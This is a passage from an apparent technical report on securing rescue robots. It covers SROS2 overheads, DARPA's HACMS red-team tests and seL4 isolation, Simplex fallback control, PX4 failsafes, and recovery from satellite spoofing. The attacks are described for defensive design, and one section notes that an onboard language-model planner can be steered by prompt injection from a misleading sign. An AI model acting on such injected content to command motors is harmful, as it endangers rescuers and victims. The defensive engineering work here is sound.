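Attackers can also steal keys from the robot. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) describes a scenario in which someone alters a vehicle's encryption software, obtains the keys, and takes the vehicle out at night while the owner sleeps. The paper notes that secure boot protects only up to the operating system, so it may not detect this change. The keys would be safer in a chip that never reveals them.

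### What the protection costs

Sakib and colleagues cite research showing that developers often switch DDS security off because it slows their robots down. The newest measurements come from a hospital system. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) compares DDS with and without security, over cable and over a wireless link. Security increased the average delay of small messages, noticeably so at 32 bytes, because encrypting and authenticating a message has a fixed cost however short it is. Sending messages in batches spreads that cost:

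cost per message = fixed cost ÷ messages in the batch + cost per byte × message size

Sending messages in batches of ten cuts the fixed part by 90%. But if the motion controller sends 100 speed commands a second, the first message in each batch has to wait 90 milliseconds for the tenth. Batching therefore suits logs and status reports better than motor commands.

The best figures for processor load on a robot are still from 2022, when Deng and colleagues tested small wheeled robots with Raspberry Pi computers, which are cheap and slow. Navigation used 42.5% of the processor and exploring used 45.2%, and switching on SROS2 did not raise either figure significantly. They also tested their own remedy for the flaws, which encrypts each message so that only the programs entitled to it can read it. This raised the load to 62.9% for navigation and 72.3% for exploring, and added about 4 milliseconds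 to each message.

On the example robot, a request travels from the operator link to the planner, then to the motion controller and the motor driver. Three messages at 4 milliseconds each add 12 milliseconds of delay. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 6 millimetres in that time. A legged robot on stairs can tolerate less delay, but even there SROS2 alone should add less than 12 milliseconds.

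The 2022 delay tests used messages of up to 4,096 bytes, so they do not show whether a cheap computer could keep up with encrypted video. One uncompressed colour picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes up about 2.8 million bytes. At 30 pictures a second, the robot would have to encrypt about 83 million bytes every second, then decrypt them separately for each program that uses the pictures.

### How strict should a robot be on the inside?

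Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues (2018) argue in *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* that a robot's internal connections need to be secured as strictly as its external ones. Their framework is a checklist for testing a robot's hardware, networks, firmware and applications. They point out that internal connections are easier to reach than they seem, because unplugging a part can expose an internal port, and robots typically leave such ports unprotected. They also cite research by Cerrudo and Apa, who found exposed ports on commercial robots including Baxter, the UR3 and Pepper.

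In their framework, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues criticise an earlier one by Shyvakov (2017), who reasoned that normal users are not supposed to connect to a robot's internal network. He wanted the robot to detect unknown devices but accepted that limited hardware might make full monitoring impossible. They object that his reasoning relies on attackers not knowing how the robot works inside, though they concede that limited hardware and the need for speed can make internal protection difficult.

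Moulard and colleagues make a narrower case for lighter security inside the robot. If the manufacturer has written or carefully checked a motion sensor's software, they consider it acceptable for that software to exchange unprotected messages with other sensor software, so that the robot can combine the readings faster. They add that such trust is never ideal. The two positions are similar, and Gorka Olalde and David Mayoral appear to have worked on both documents.

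The published flaws support the stricter view. The Go2 let anyone on its network use an internal topic, the MiR-100's Wi-Fi led to its safety controller, and the Vision 60's open ports led to its internal network. In each case the manufacturer had assumed outsiders would not get that far. But these robots had little or no internal protection, so they show that an open interior is dangerous, not that it needs exactly the same protection as the perimeter. The framework also comes from Alias Robotics, which sells robot security.

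Simplicity is a better reason than speed to limit ROS 2 security settings, at least for small messages. Sabouri reports that many ROS 2 systems have only part of their security set up, which leaves them open to replay attacks and unauthorised subscriptions while their developers believe they are protected. A short permission table that somebody has tested may be safer than a complete one that nobody understands. Developers can test the setup by connecting a laptop without a certificate and checking whether it can read or publish anything.

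A VPN, an encrypted connection between computers, is simpler to set up because the brigade needs credentials only for each computer, not for each group of programs. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes running ROS 2 through a VPN as an additional layer. A VPN would keep the stranger's laptop out, but a compromised camera program on the robot's main computer would already be inside the VPN and could still command the motors.

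For the example robot, it makes sense to choose the protection for each topic separately. Track speeds, routes and stop commands are small messages that can lead to injury, so they should always have full protection. On the main computer, the camera program can pass pictures to the detector through shared memory without encryption, as long as the operating system keeps other programs out of that memory. Pictures sent off the computer need encryption. If the crew plugs in a sensor borrowed from another agency, that sensor should get its own enclave, with permission only to publish its readings.

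## DARPA's secure helicopter and a throwable police robot: containing an intrusion

SROS2's permissions stop protecting a robot once an attacker controls its operating system, because the operating system holds the keys. DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the Subterranean Challenge, worked on this problem between 2012 and 2017 through a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The researchers wanted to stop an intruder who took over one component, such as the camera, from getting any further.

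### What the testers could reach

DARPA also hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, and gave them each vehicle's documentation and source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team found serious flaws in every original vehicle within six weeks. While the quadcopter was flying, the team could make it ignore its operator, and they could also crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving other companies' software. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by researchers on the project.

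After the first rebuild of the quadcopter, the Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed. DARPA then made the test harder for the defenders by giving the team root access to the part of each aircraft's mission computer that ran the camera software, which let the team run any program there. The team destroyed the quadcopter's camera application during a flight, but the aircraft flew on normally. After six weeks, the team had not broken out of that part of the computer on either aircraft.

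Starting the attackers inside the camera software isolates one factor in the chance of a successful attack:

P(reach flight controls) = P(take over camera) × P(escape, given control of the camera)

Giving the attackers root access sets the first factor, the chance of a break-in, to 100%, so the test measures only the second, the chance of escape. Professionals with the source code tried for six weeks and failed, which is good evidence that escape is difficult but cannot show that it is impossible.

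In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona with people on board during two cyberattacks, both of which failed. One used tampered camera software, of the kind a compromised supplier might deliver, in an attempt to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The other used an infected device in a USB socket in an attempt to disable the camera.

DARPA left some attacks out of the programme. It concentrated on remote attacks, assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and accepted in its requirements that nobody can prevent jamming. The USB test covered a malicious maintenance worker, but not someone who takes the machine apart, as a stranger might after digging a rescue robot out of the rubble.

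### Separate memory and named channels

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the memory and the processor. It runs with full privileges, so a flaw in it can expose the whole system. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, while seL4, the microkernel used on the HACMS mission computers, has about 10,000. With seL4, separate components outside the kernel do most of what Linux does inside its kernel, such as running device drivers.

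Each component has its own memory. To use anything else, it needs a capability, which refers to one object and lists what the component may do with it. One component might have a capability to send on a channel, and another to receive. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a component cannot forge one.

On the example robot, the camera program would have capabilities for the camera hardware and for a channel that carries pictures, but none for the motor driver. An intruder in the camera program could send false pictures. The kernel would block any attempt to write to the motor driver's memory, even if the intruder had root access to a copy of Linux inside the camera component.

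The researchers call this protection integrity. If W(A) is the data that the access rules let component A change, then whatever A does:

data that A changes ⊆ W(A)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A related property, authority confinement, ensures that A never gains more rights than the rules allow.

A component can also hold a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. This let Boeing's engineers keep old software that nobody had time to rewrite. They first moved all of the helicopter's mission software into one virtual machine, which added no security by itself. They then split that machine into several, with restricted channels between them, and rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4. The engineers expected the camera and Wi-Fi software to have flaws and left it in a Linux virtual machine.

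### What it means to prove a kernel correct

A specification is a mathematical description of what a program should do. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code never does anything else:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

If no behaviour in the specification lets one component overwrite another, then the code cannot do it either.

Suppose a program has to copy an incoming message into a 64-byte space. If the message length is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible lengths, and a tester might try a few hundred. A proof can cover them all with two cases. If the length is 64 or less, the message fits, and if it is more, the program refuses it. The seL4 proof is of the same kind but runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code, and another program checks every step.

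The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the researchers completed the proof in 2009. This is the developers' own count, but it is more credible because they also admit to finding errors in unverified parts of the kernel.

### Rejecting malformed messages

A secure kernel does not help much if the program that receives the operator's commands has a flaw. That program needs a parser, which turns incoming bytes into values such as a speed or a position. Faulty parsers account for a significant share of successful attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

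The HACMS team wrote much of the critical software in Ivory, a language from the US company Galois. A tool translates Ivory programs into C, but Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause many memory errors. For example, every array has a fixed length, and a program cannot calculate its own memory addresses, so a message that is too long cannot overwrite neighbouring data. UniBLEed, the attack on Unitree's G1 EDU, depended on a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software.

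Fisher and colleagues report proofs that the quadcopter drops every malformed or unauthenticated message and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The second proof is necessary because a quadcopter that dropped every message would also meet the first condition.

A well-formed message can still be harmful. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because the designers of a military drone cannot know what its user will need. They saw no easy remedy if an attacker impersonates that user. Fire brigades lend tablets to other agencies, so they also need limits on what a valid command can do.

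### The path from the camera to the flight controls

Each aircraft had two computers. The mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera software, and the flight computer kept the aircraft in the air. The table traces an attack that starts in the helicopter's camera software.

| Step | Original software | Rebuilt software |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the camera software | The attacker is inside the Linux system that runs all the mission software | The attacker is inside one virtual machine |
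| Reach the mission manager, which directs the flight | Possible through the shared operating system | Possible only by sending messages on a named channel |
| Change the route | The attacker sends new waypoints to the flight computer | The mission manager checks what it receives, and the camera has no channel to the flight computer |
| Result | The attacker chooses where the helicopter goes | The helicopter keeps flying safely, possibly without its camera |

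Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes the USB attack, which took a different path. The helicopter was using its camera for guidance. The virus moved from the data-logging program to the camera software and made the camera fold away, so the crew had to abandon the mission. In the rebuilt version, the logging program and the camera software each had their own copy of Linux in a separate partition, and the virus could not cross between them.

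For rescue work, the USB attack is the more worrying of the two, even though it never touched the flight controls. A tracked robot that can still drive but has no video can't search a room. The quadcopter test showed that isolation does not protect the video from an intruder who is already in the camera software. A designer can at least keep the camera program small and send its video to the operator and the person detector through separate channels. Then an intruder who gets into the detector, which is far more complex than the camera program, can't cut off the operator's view.

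### A contained component can still send false data

Like SROS2, seL4 cannot check whether a permitted message is true. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the worst an intruder in the helicopter's camera software could do to other components was send incorrect data to the mission manager. The mission manager therefore validated the data it received.

Validation limits the damage an intruder can do but doesn't prevent it. If the mission manager accepts any target position within 50 metres of the previous one, the intruder can move the target repeatedly, by up to 50 metres each time.

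HACMS added a geofence as a backstop, a separate, verified program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a malicious maintenance worker nor a tampered camera could take the Little Bird out of that area.

Draper Laboratory led the Red Team, and its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), mentions a geofence violation on one of the programme's aircraft, which it does not name. The violation happened because the specification did not match what people wanted the geofence to do. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of its braking was poor.

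A vehicle moving at speed v that slows down at a rate a needs this distance to stop:

d = v² ÷ (2a)

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and, in the model used to verify its braking program, can slow by 5 metres per second every second. In the model, it stops in 10 metres. If it slows at only half that rate on gravel, it needs 20 metres. It will still be moving at about 7 metres per second when it reaches an obstacle 10 metres away, even if the proof of the braking program has no errors.

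### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Status | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's C code does only what its specification allows | Proved for certain processors and settings | Assumes that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly |
| A component cannot change data without permission | Proved for certain processors and settings | Assumes correct permissions and no device that overwrites memory on its own |
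| A component cannot learn another's secrets | Proved for the channels in the hardware model | Leaves out timing |
| The quadcopter drops malformed and unauthenticated messages | Proved | Depends on strong encryption and a secret key |
| The whole helicopter is secure | Not proved | Rests on testing and engineering analysis |

The figures for the kernel come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Its condition about devices matters for robots because many cameras use direct memory access (DMA), which writes pictures to memory without going through the processor. An intruder who controls the camera's driver might make the camera write over the kernel. To prevent this, designers can verify the driver or use a hardware unit that restricts each device to its own part of memory. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed seL4, set stricter conditions for the original proof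 about secrets, requiring DMA to be off and the channels between partitions to stay fixed.

Timing leaks arise when components share a processor, because one component can time its own operations and infer something about what another has just done. If an intruder in the camera software learned the key for the operator link this way, an accomplice outside could forge commands to steer the robot. Sison (2026) describes work on extending the seL4 proofs to timing. Some of the Intel-type and Arm processors that researchers examined lacked the instructions needed to clear all traces of one component before another runs, so software alone could not close every leak on them. A separate chip that stored the key and did all the operations using it would keep those operations off the shared processor.

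The setup can also be wrong. A system of this kind has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistaken capability opens an unintended channel. The seL4 researchers built a tool, CAmkES, that generates the setup from a diagram of components and produces a proof that the two match. The helicopter's verification was less complete. Cofer and colleagues state that most of their build tool had no formal verification, and that the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. They accepted VxWorks because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

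DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. Draper Laboratory credits the programme with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained at the end. The two accounts differ partly in scope. Cofer and colleagues report no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts of the two aircraft, while Draper Laboratory assessed whole vehicles, including communications that DARPA had mostly left out of scope. Draper Laboratory also warns that non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed and could build an insecure system as a result. This warning matters for a small robot manufacturer, which is unlikely to have a proof specialist on staff.

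### A throwable robot for police and firefighters

Galois later worked with ReconRobotics, a US company that makes the Throwbot, a small robot that police officers or soldiers throw into a building to see inside before they enter. The main source for the project, Galois' promotional *Rigorous Robot Security*, reports that ReconRobotics has deployed 7,000 to 7,500 robots for police, firefighting, search and rescue, and military use.

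Andrew Drenner, the company's chief technology officer, explains that the older robots ran on simple microcontrollers and never connected to a network, which limited the ways to attack them. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) wants the new robot to join the same network as other equipment and relay messages for other robots. SOCOM's call for proposals, *Small Unmanned Ground Robotic Systems*, asks for a "cyber hardened" robot that soldiers can control from an Android device they already wear.

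Galois first worked with the company and the military to define requirements, using guidance from NIST. It then built a digital model of the robot's hardware and software, which records what data each component sends and receives. Galois attached each requirement to the components that must meet it. A requirement to encrypt video, for instance, might apply to the radio and the program that sends the pictures. Galois claims that its tools can then check automatically whether every requirement has a suitable component.

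For each flow of data, the engineers ask what would happen if an attacker published, altered or blocked it, and rate each outcome as low, medium or high. In Galois's example, live video may not need isolation if publishing it would do little harm, but it needs strong protection if blocking it would do great harm. The ratings depend on the job, since leaked video of a flooded field may not matter, whereas the San Francisco leak could have helped a suspect hide.

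The tools also flag any component that belongs to two groups that should be separate. On the example robot, a program that handled both public video and motor commands would connect the two groups, so the designers would have to split it or justify trusting it.

Galois doesn't report using seL4 on the Throwbot or give any results from attacks on the new robot. The project was finishing its first phase, a feasibility study, and the companies hoped to enter a second. The method is plausible, but nobody outside the two companies has shown how much safer it makes the robot.

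### Tracing the effect of a change

The model should also help after the robot is in service. Galois claims that if ReconRobotics installs a new camera, the engineers can add its details and automatically see what the change affects. In principle, the software follows the arrows for data flow from the changed component to every component they lead to, directly or through others.

Suppose the fire brigade gives the example robot a new camera. With the seven programs from the SROS2 permission table, the trace goes:

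camera → person detector and operator link → motion controller and planner → motor driver

A change to the camera can therefore affect five of the other six programs, all except the lidar. If the manufacturer had to fully retest all five, the trace would save very little work.

To be useful, the model must also record what each component checks. The motion controller limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second whatever the detector reports, so a new camera cannot raise that limit unless the update also changes the limit's code or permissions. The rule about stopping one metre from a person depends on the detector, which may work less well with the new camera's pictures, so the manufacturer should repeat the test of that rule before sending out the update.

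A trace also misses anything the engineers leave out of the model. If the new camera has its own Wi-Fi connection and they omit that connection, the model will show no new entry point. Automatic code analysis can find some forgotten connections, but the manufacturer still needs to examine the real device.

### Cost and speed

According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, the proof took 11 more, and improving the tools took another nine. A robot manufacturer does not have to repeat this work, because the kernel and its proof are public, but it does have to divide up its own software, which can take considerable effort. Pike (2016) describes a team of three engineers who had 18 months to produce a first secure autopilot for the quadcopter.

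*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that developers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. Fisher and colleagues are more cautious and list expertise, effort and delay as obstacles. It is encouraging that Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, but they could ask the researchers who had built the tools for help. The claim of lower cost may hold for an aircraft maker that already pays for years of safety testing, but it is less convincing for a company that sells a few hundred rescue robots.

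Speed is a smaller problem. In a standard test, sending a message through seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same family. At that rate, sending 1,000 messages a second would use about 0.02% of a processor that runs a billion cycles a second, not counting the work done by the programs at each end. The helicopter's pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. On a small robot, memory is more likely to run short than processor time, because each virtual machine needs its own copy of Linux.

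### Where a large learned model fits

Isolation works best when only a few small components have to be correct. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns of diminishing returns if security depends on too many components or on very large ones. A language model that plans routes is very large, and nobody can write a complete specification of a good plan for a collapsed building. The designer should therefore treat the model as untrusted, like the helicopter's camera software, and keep the fixed action filter and the motor limits in small components outside it.

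Running such a model makes the assumptions behind the proofs harder to meet. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes of memory. Separate copies for two tasks would take up 28 gigabytes, so designers will be tempted to let the tasks share one, which creates a path between them. The model also needs a powerful computer with many processor cores and usually a graphics chip, which reads and writes memory directly. The seL4 project lists multicore operation among the unverified configurations in which people have found errors.

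A simpler arrangement puts the model on its own computer and connects it by one narrow link to a small computer that runs seL4 and controls the motors. The two computers share no memory or processor, so an intruder on the model's computer can affect the other only by sending messages over the link. Prompt injection would still work, because a model that has followed a misleading sign can send well-formed requests. The second computer adds weight and uses battery power, which may rule it out on a robot that someone has to throw through a window.

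Recent projects to extend formal methods to larger military systems are mostly still plans. In June 2025 Riverside Research and Anduril announced that they would apply DARPA's tools to Anduril's Lattice software, according to WashingtonExec's *Riverside Research, Anduril Partner to Eliminate Cyber Vulnerabilities at the Tactical Edge* (2025). The US Air Force intends to use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience*. Neither announcement gives a rescue-robot manufacturer a tested design for a large learned model. To develop one, a manufacturer could start by repeating the HACMS test, giving attackers root access to the model's computer and six weeks to reach the motors.

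## Fallback control: what the robot does when it cannot trust its link or sensors

A fallback controller can take over when the operator link drops, when the satellite position no longer agrees with the lidar, or when an intruder gets into the planner. In the last case, isolation can keep the intruder away from the motors, but the robot still needs something else to drive it.

### The Simplex design

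Simplex is the best-known way to combine the two controllers. It pairs a capable main controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple, well-tested fallback, and a monitor selects which one controls the robot. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new control software on dangerous machines. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to a 1998 paper.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program first and checks that its answer is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the computer uses the slow program instead, so the list is always sorted, usually quickly.

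A robot's commands are harder to check, because nobody can define the correct way to steer through a collapsed building. The monitor therefore checks only whether the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe after the command. If R is the set of situations from which the fallback can do that, the rule is:

main controller drives, if every situation the robot could reach before the next check is in R

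fallback controller drives, otherwise

The main controller may behave oddly or inefficiently as long as the robot stays inside R. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The new controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

A second copy of the main controller would not do the fallback controller's job. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share faults, so a sign that misleads one copy of a planner would probably mislead the other.

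The fallback also has to be out of the intruder's reach and run on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested such an arrangement on a small rover, with the learned controller running under Linux in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another. The monitor enforced limits such as a top speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, because it is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. They report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. Their system can also shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup, but they did not study that feature.

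### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose a robot faster than the tracked one is crossing a car park at 1.5 metres per second, and there is a hole ahead. The fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and half a second passes between the sensor reading and the start of braking. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the robot needs:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 0.75 + 1.125 ≈ 1.9 metres

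The monitor must switch to the fallback while the hole is at least that far away. If it switches at 1.5 metres, the robot will fall in even though the fallback works correctly.

A slower reaction increases the distance quickly:

| Reaction time | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Distance needed at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.9 metres | 0.4 metres |
| 1 second | 2.6 metres | 0.6 metres |
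| 2 seconds | 4.1 metres | 1.1 metres |
| 3.5 seconds | 6.4 metres | 1.9 metres |

The last row shows what happens if the robot waits for three suspicious seconds in a row before reacting, as a detector might to avoid false alarms. The monitor should therefore switch when the hole gets too close, without waiting to find out whether an attack is the cause. The table also shows the advantage of moving slowly, since a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second can take 3.5 seconds to react and still stop within 1.9 metres.

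The monitor's calculation takes very little of this time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) presents a Simplex system built for mobile robots that chooses between several fallback controllers. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The robot in the car park travels 6 millimetres in the worst-case time.

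People move, so they need more room than a hole does. The robot takes two seconds to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time. The monitor would have to act when the person is 4.7 metres away. If dust limits the lidar's view to d metres, the rule gives a top speed instead:

v = a × (√(t² + 2d ÷ a) − t)

When the robot can see 1 metre ahead, that is 1 metre per second, which is still too fast if a person might walk out of the dust.

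Two attacks in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), tested on an emulated drone with the ArduPilot autopilot, show the difference between switching to fallback control in time and switching too late. When the sensors kept delivering old data, the failsafe landed the drone safely every time, although it had drifted 1 to 16 metres off course on average. When the sensors delivered default values instead, the failsafe always came on after about 1.2 seconds, but by then the drone was outside R. The controller could no longer stabilise it, and it crashed every time.

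### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, is a standard for run-time assurance modeled on Simplex. It is written mainly for drones with software that nobody can certify in the usual way, such as a learned autopilot.

The standard uses two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the system has failed. The monitor switches to fallback control at the inner one. In the car park, the outer limit is the edge of the hole, and the inner limit is 1.9 metres before it, plus a margin for measurement error. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

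They also have to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (situations some monitor can detect) ∩ (situations some fallback can handle)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. In thick dust, the tracked robot's fallback can still brake, but a monitor that relies on lidar can't detect the hole, so the robot is outside the coverage. The standard prohibits using the system there. Rescue teams could hardly follow this rule fully, since dust is normal in their work. They could extend the coverage by adding a bumper switch and driving at a crawl, or they could knowingly risk the robot.

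The security weak point is the data that the monitor and fallback use. They may use only data that has passed range and consistency checks. Such checks reject a compass heading of 400 degrees but may miss a satellite position that an attacker shifts slowly. The standard covers main controllers that behave incorrectly, and none of its requirements deals specifically with falsified inputs. It also leaves the thresholds and the acceptable rate of false alarms to the designer, so a brigade should ask the manufacturer for those numbers.

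The safest fallback also depends on where the robot is. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone with a monitor that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from reaching a populated one. That makes sense over empty fields, but over a disaster site a falling drone could hit the people it was sent to help.

### How PX4 responds to failures

The open-source drone autopilot PX4 has built-in fallback actions, which its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists in order of severity: warn the pilot, hold position, return home, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which can open a parachute. If two failures trigger different actions, the drone takes the more severe one. Before most actions, it holds position for a set time so that the pilot can notice and override the action.

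When the drone loses the signal from its handheld controller, it keeps following the last stick command until a timeout ends. At 10 metres per second, a one-second timeout means 10 metres of flight with nobody in control. A drone without this failsafe does worse. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports that a Crazyflie, a very small drone with no safe mode, crashed when jammed in autonomous flight. In manual flight, it held the last command until a new one arrived.

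If PX4 loses its position in autonomous flight, it tries to return home. If it can't, it lands, or just descends if it has no position estimate. But this failsafe starts only when position data stops arriving or the drone's estimate of its position error grows too large, and a smooth false signal may cause neither. PX4 can also compare two satellite receivers and react if they differ by more than 5 metres for two seconds, but by default it only issues a warning, and two receivers on one drone will usually pick up the same false signal.

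PX4's virtual fence normally acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner fence with a milder action. The documentation recommends placing it at least v² ÷ (2a) inside the outer fence, where v is the drone's speed and a is its deceleration. This is the braking part of the distance in the car park example. The documentation advises a larger margin to allow for wind and position errors.

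### Why the usual responses can fail in a rescue

A stopped robot is an obstacle, even if stopping seems like the safest choice. A 60-centimetre-wide robot stopped on a 90-centimetre-wide staircase leaves only 30 centimetres for firefighters carrying a casualty down. The fallback should therefore move the robot beside a wall or back to the last wide spot before stopping it. The robot also needs a handle and a manual brake release, although it will roll down a slope once the brakes are released.

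A tracked robot stands still without power, but a legged robot holds itself up with its motors and falls when they switch off. On stairs, it may fall on someone. A stop command should therefore make a legged robot sit down, and cutting the power should be the last resort. The legs have to stay powered until the body is lowered, so the balance controller, joint sensors and battery must all work during an attack.

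Landing causes different problems. The relay drone above the apartment block might come down on loose rubble, or through the gap in the roof onto the people below. Landing would also cut the link to the tracked robot inside. A drone over floodwater has nowhere to land.

Returning home depends on a position that may be false. If the estimate is wrong by e, the robot stops when the estimate reaches home, so its true position is:

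true position = home − e

If the robot's position estimate is 34 metres too far east, the robot ends up 34 metres west of home. The attacker can also change the error along the way. Sabouri lists attacks that make a robot falsely register that it has arrived, push it past its target or turn it onto the wrong path. Even with a correct position, a drone that flies home shows anyone watching where its crew is, which matters in a city where a second strike may follow.

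Inside a building, a ground robot can retrace its path without satellite navigation. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) tested a related skill on a robot that had lost the line it was following. The robot turned on the spot to look for the line and, if necessary, drove to a position it had stored earlier. It found the line again in 86.6% of 119 cases, with a median recovery time of 3.26 seconds. The test did not involve an attacker. Recovery sometimes failed because stored positions were too far apart, obstacles hid the line, or errors in the camera-based position estimate sent the robot further away. Rubble would make all three problems more common.

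Continuing alone is often best when concrete has blocked the link, since the robot can finish a room and report later, but it is the worst choice if an intruder is controlling the robot. The robot also needs a limit on how long it continues, such as the battery charge required for the way back. PX4, for example, starts the return when the remaining flight time falls to the time the return would take. According to its documentation, this rule never applies if there is no estimate of the remaining time, and the pilot gets no warning.

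### A decision table

The crew should settle these choices before the search, because a robot that has lost its link can't receive instructions. The table below gives one reasonable set of choices for the example robot, its relay drone and a legged robot on the same site.

| What is wrong | Tracked robot indoors | Relay drone | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost, position sound | Finish the room, then drive back along its own track until the link returns | Hold position, then fly to a landing spot the crew chose beforehand | Finish the room, walk back, and sit down before the battery runs low |
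| Position doubtful, link working | Ignore satellite readings and slow down while the operator drives by video | Hold position with a downward camera and altimeter while the pilot takes over | Slow down while the operator chooses a place to sit |
| Link lost and position doubtful | Use lidar to pull in beside a wall, then switch on a light and a sounder | Descend slowly, using the altimeter and camera to avoid people | Step to the wall using lidar, sit down, switch on a light and a sounder |
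| Suspected takeover | Disconnect the main computer from the motors, pull in and wait | Disconnect the main computer and descend under the fallback controller | Disconnect the main computer and sit down under the fallback controller |

In the second row, the operator can help the robot because a person watching the video can recognise a doorway when the satellite receiver is wrong. The robot cannot rely on this help in the last row because an intruder may control what the operator sees. In that case, the fallback controller should use sensors connected directly to its own computer and ignore every network command except an authenticated stop.

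The third row is the least satisfactory because a robot that can neither determine its position nor call for help may be lost for the rest of the search. The light and sounder are there so that someone can find it. If people are shouting for help nearby, the sounder should pause regularly so that rescuers can hear them.

### Recovering from false sensor readings

A robot that can identify which sensor is giving false readings may be able to continue its task. *ARMOR* (2025) tested a learned drone controller against five types of physical attack. The controller completed 88% of missions on average and kept the drone under control in the rest. It never crashed, whereas an ordinary learned controller crashed under false satellite signals.

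*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studied an attack that shifts the reported positions of all the drones in a group together, so the distances between them still look right. The tests simulated 400 seconds of flight using ArduPilot's real control software, with ten runs at each attack speed. At 1 centimetre per second, the fastest speed in this test, the position error reached 3.6 metres. The recovery method gave some drones a trustworthy position reference of their own, and the others measured their distance to those drones. This cut the error to 0.45 metres for drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for the rest.

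A rescue team could copy the arrangement by placing a few radio beacons at surveyed points around the site. The beacons would need authentication, and setting them up first would take time when people may be trapped.

Results on real satellite signals are much less precise. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) tested a method that excludes manipulated signals and computes a position from the rest, using signals recorded by a smartphone receiver at Jammertest, the exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya. The method reduced the mean error by 50 to 254 metres, but the median error after recovery was still 75 metres, compared with the 10 to 50 metres or so that is normal for this kind of receiver. An error of 75 metres is tolerable for finding the right street but too large for finding the right building, so a robot that has recovered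 its position this way should not resume a search by satellite position alone.

Another 2025 study, *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, points out that earlier methods need someone to choose safe destinations before the mission. At a disaster site, a collapse can make those destinations unsafe while the mission is under way. The study's learned controller brings an attacked drone back to a safe height. It did slightly better when it used the sensors that had not been attacked than when it ignored all sensors and relied on a model of the drone's movement.

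ARMOR and the 2025 drone controller are promising, but they give up the main advantage of Simplex. Because they are learned, nobody can check them as thoroughly as a program that brakes, and an attacker may find inputs that mislead them too. They fit best between the main controller and the simple fallback. The robot can try learned recovery while it is well inside R, but the monitor should still switch to braking or landing when the robot nears the edge of R.

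### Triggering the fallback on purpose

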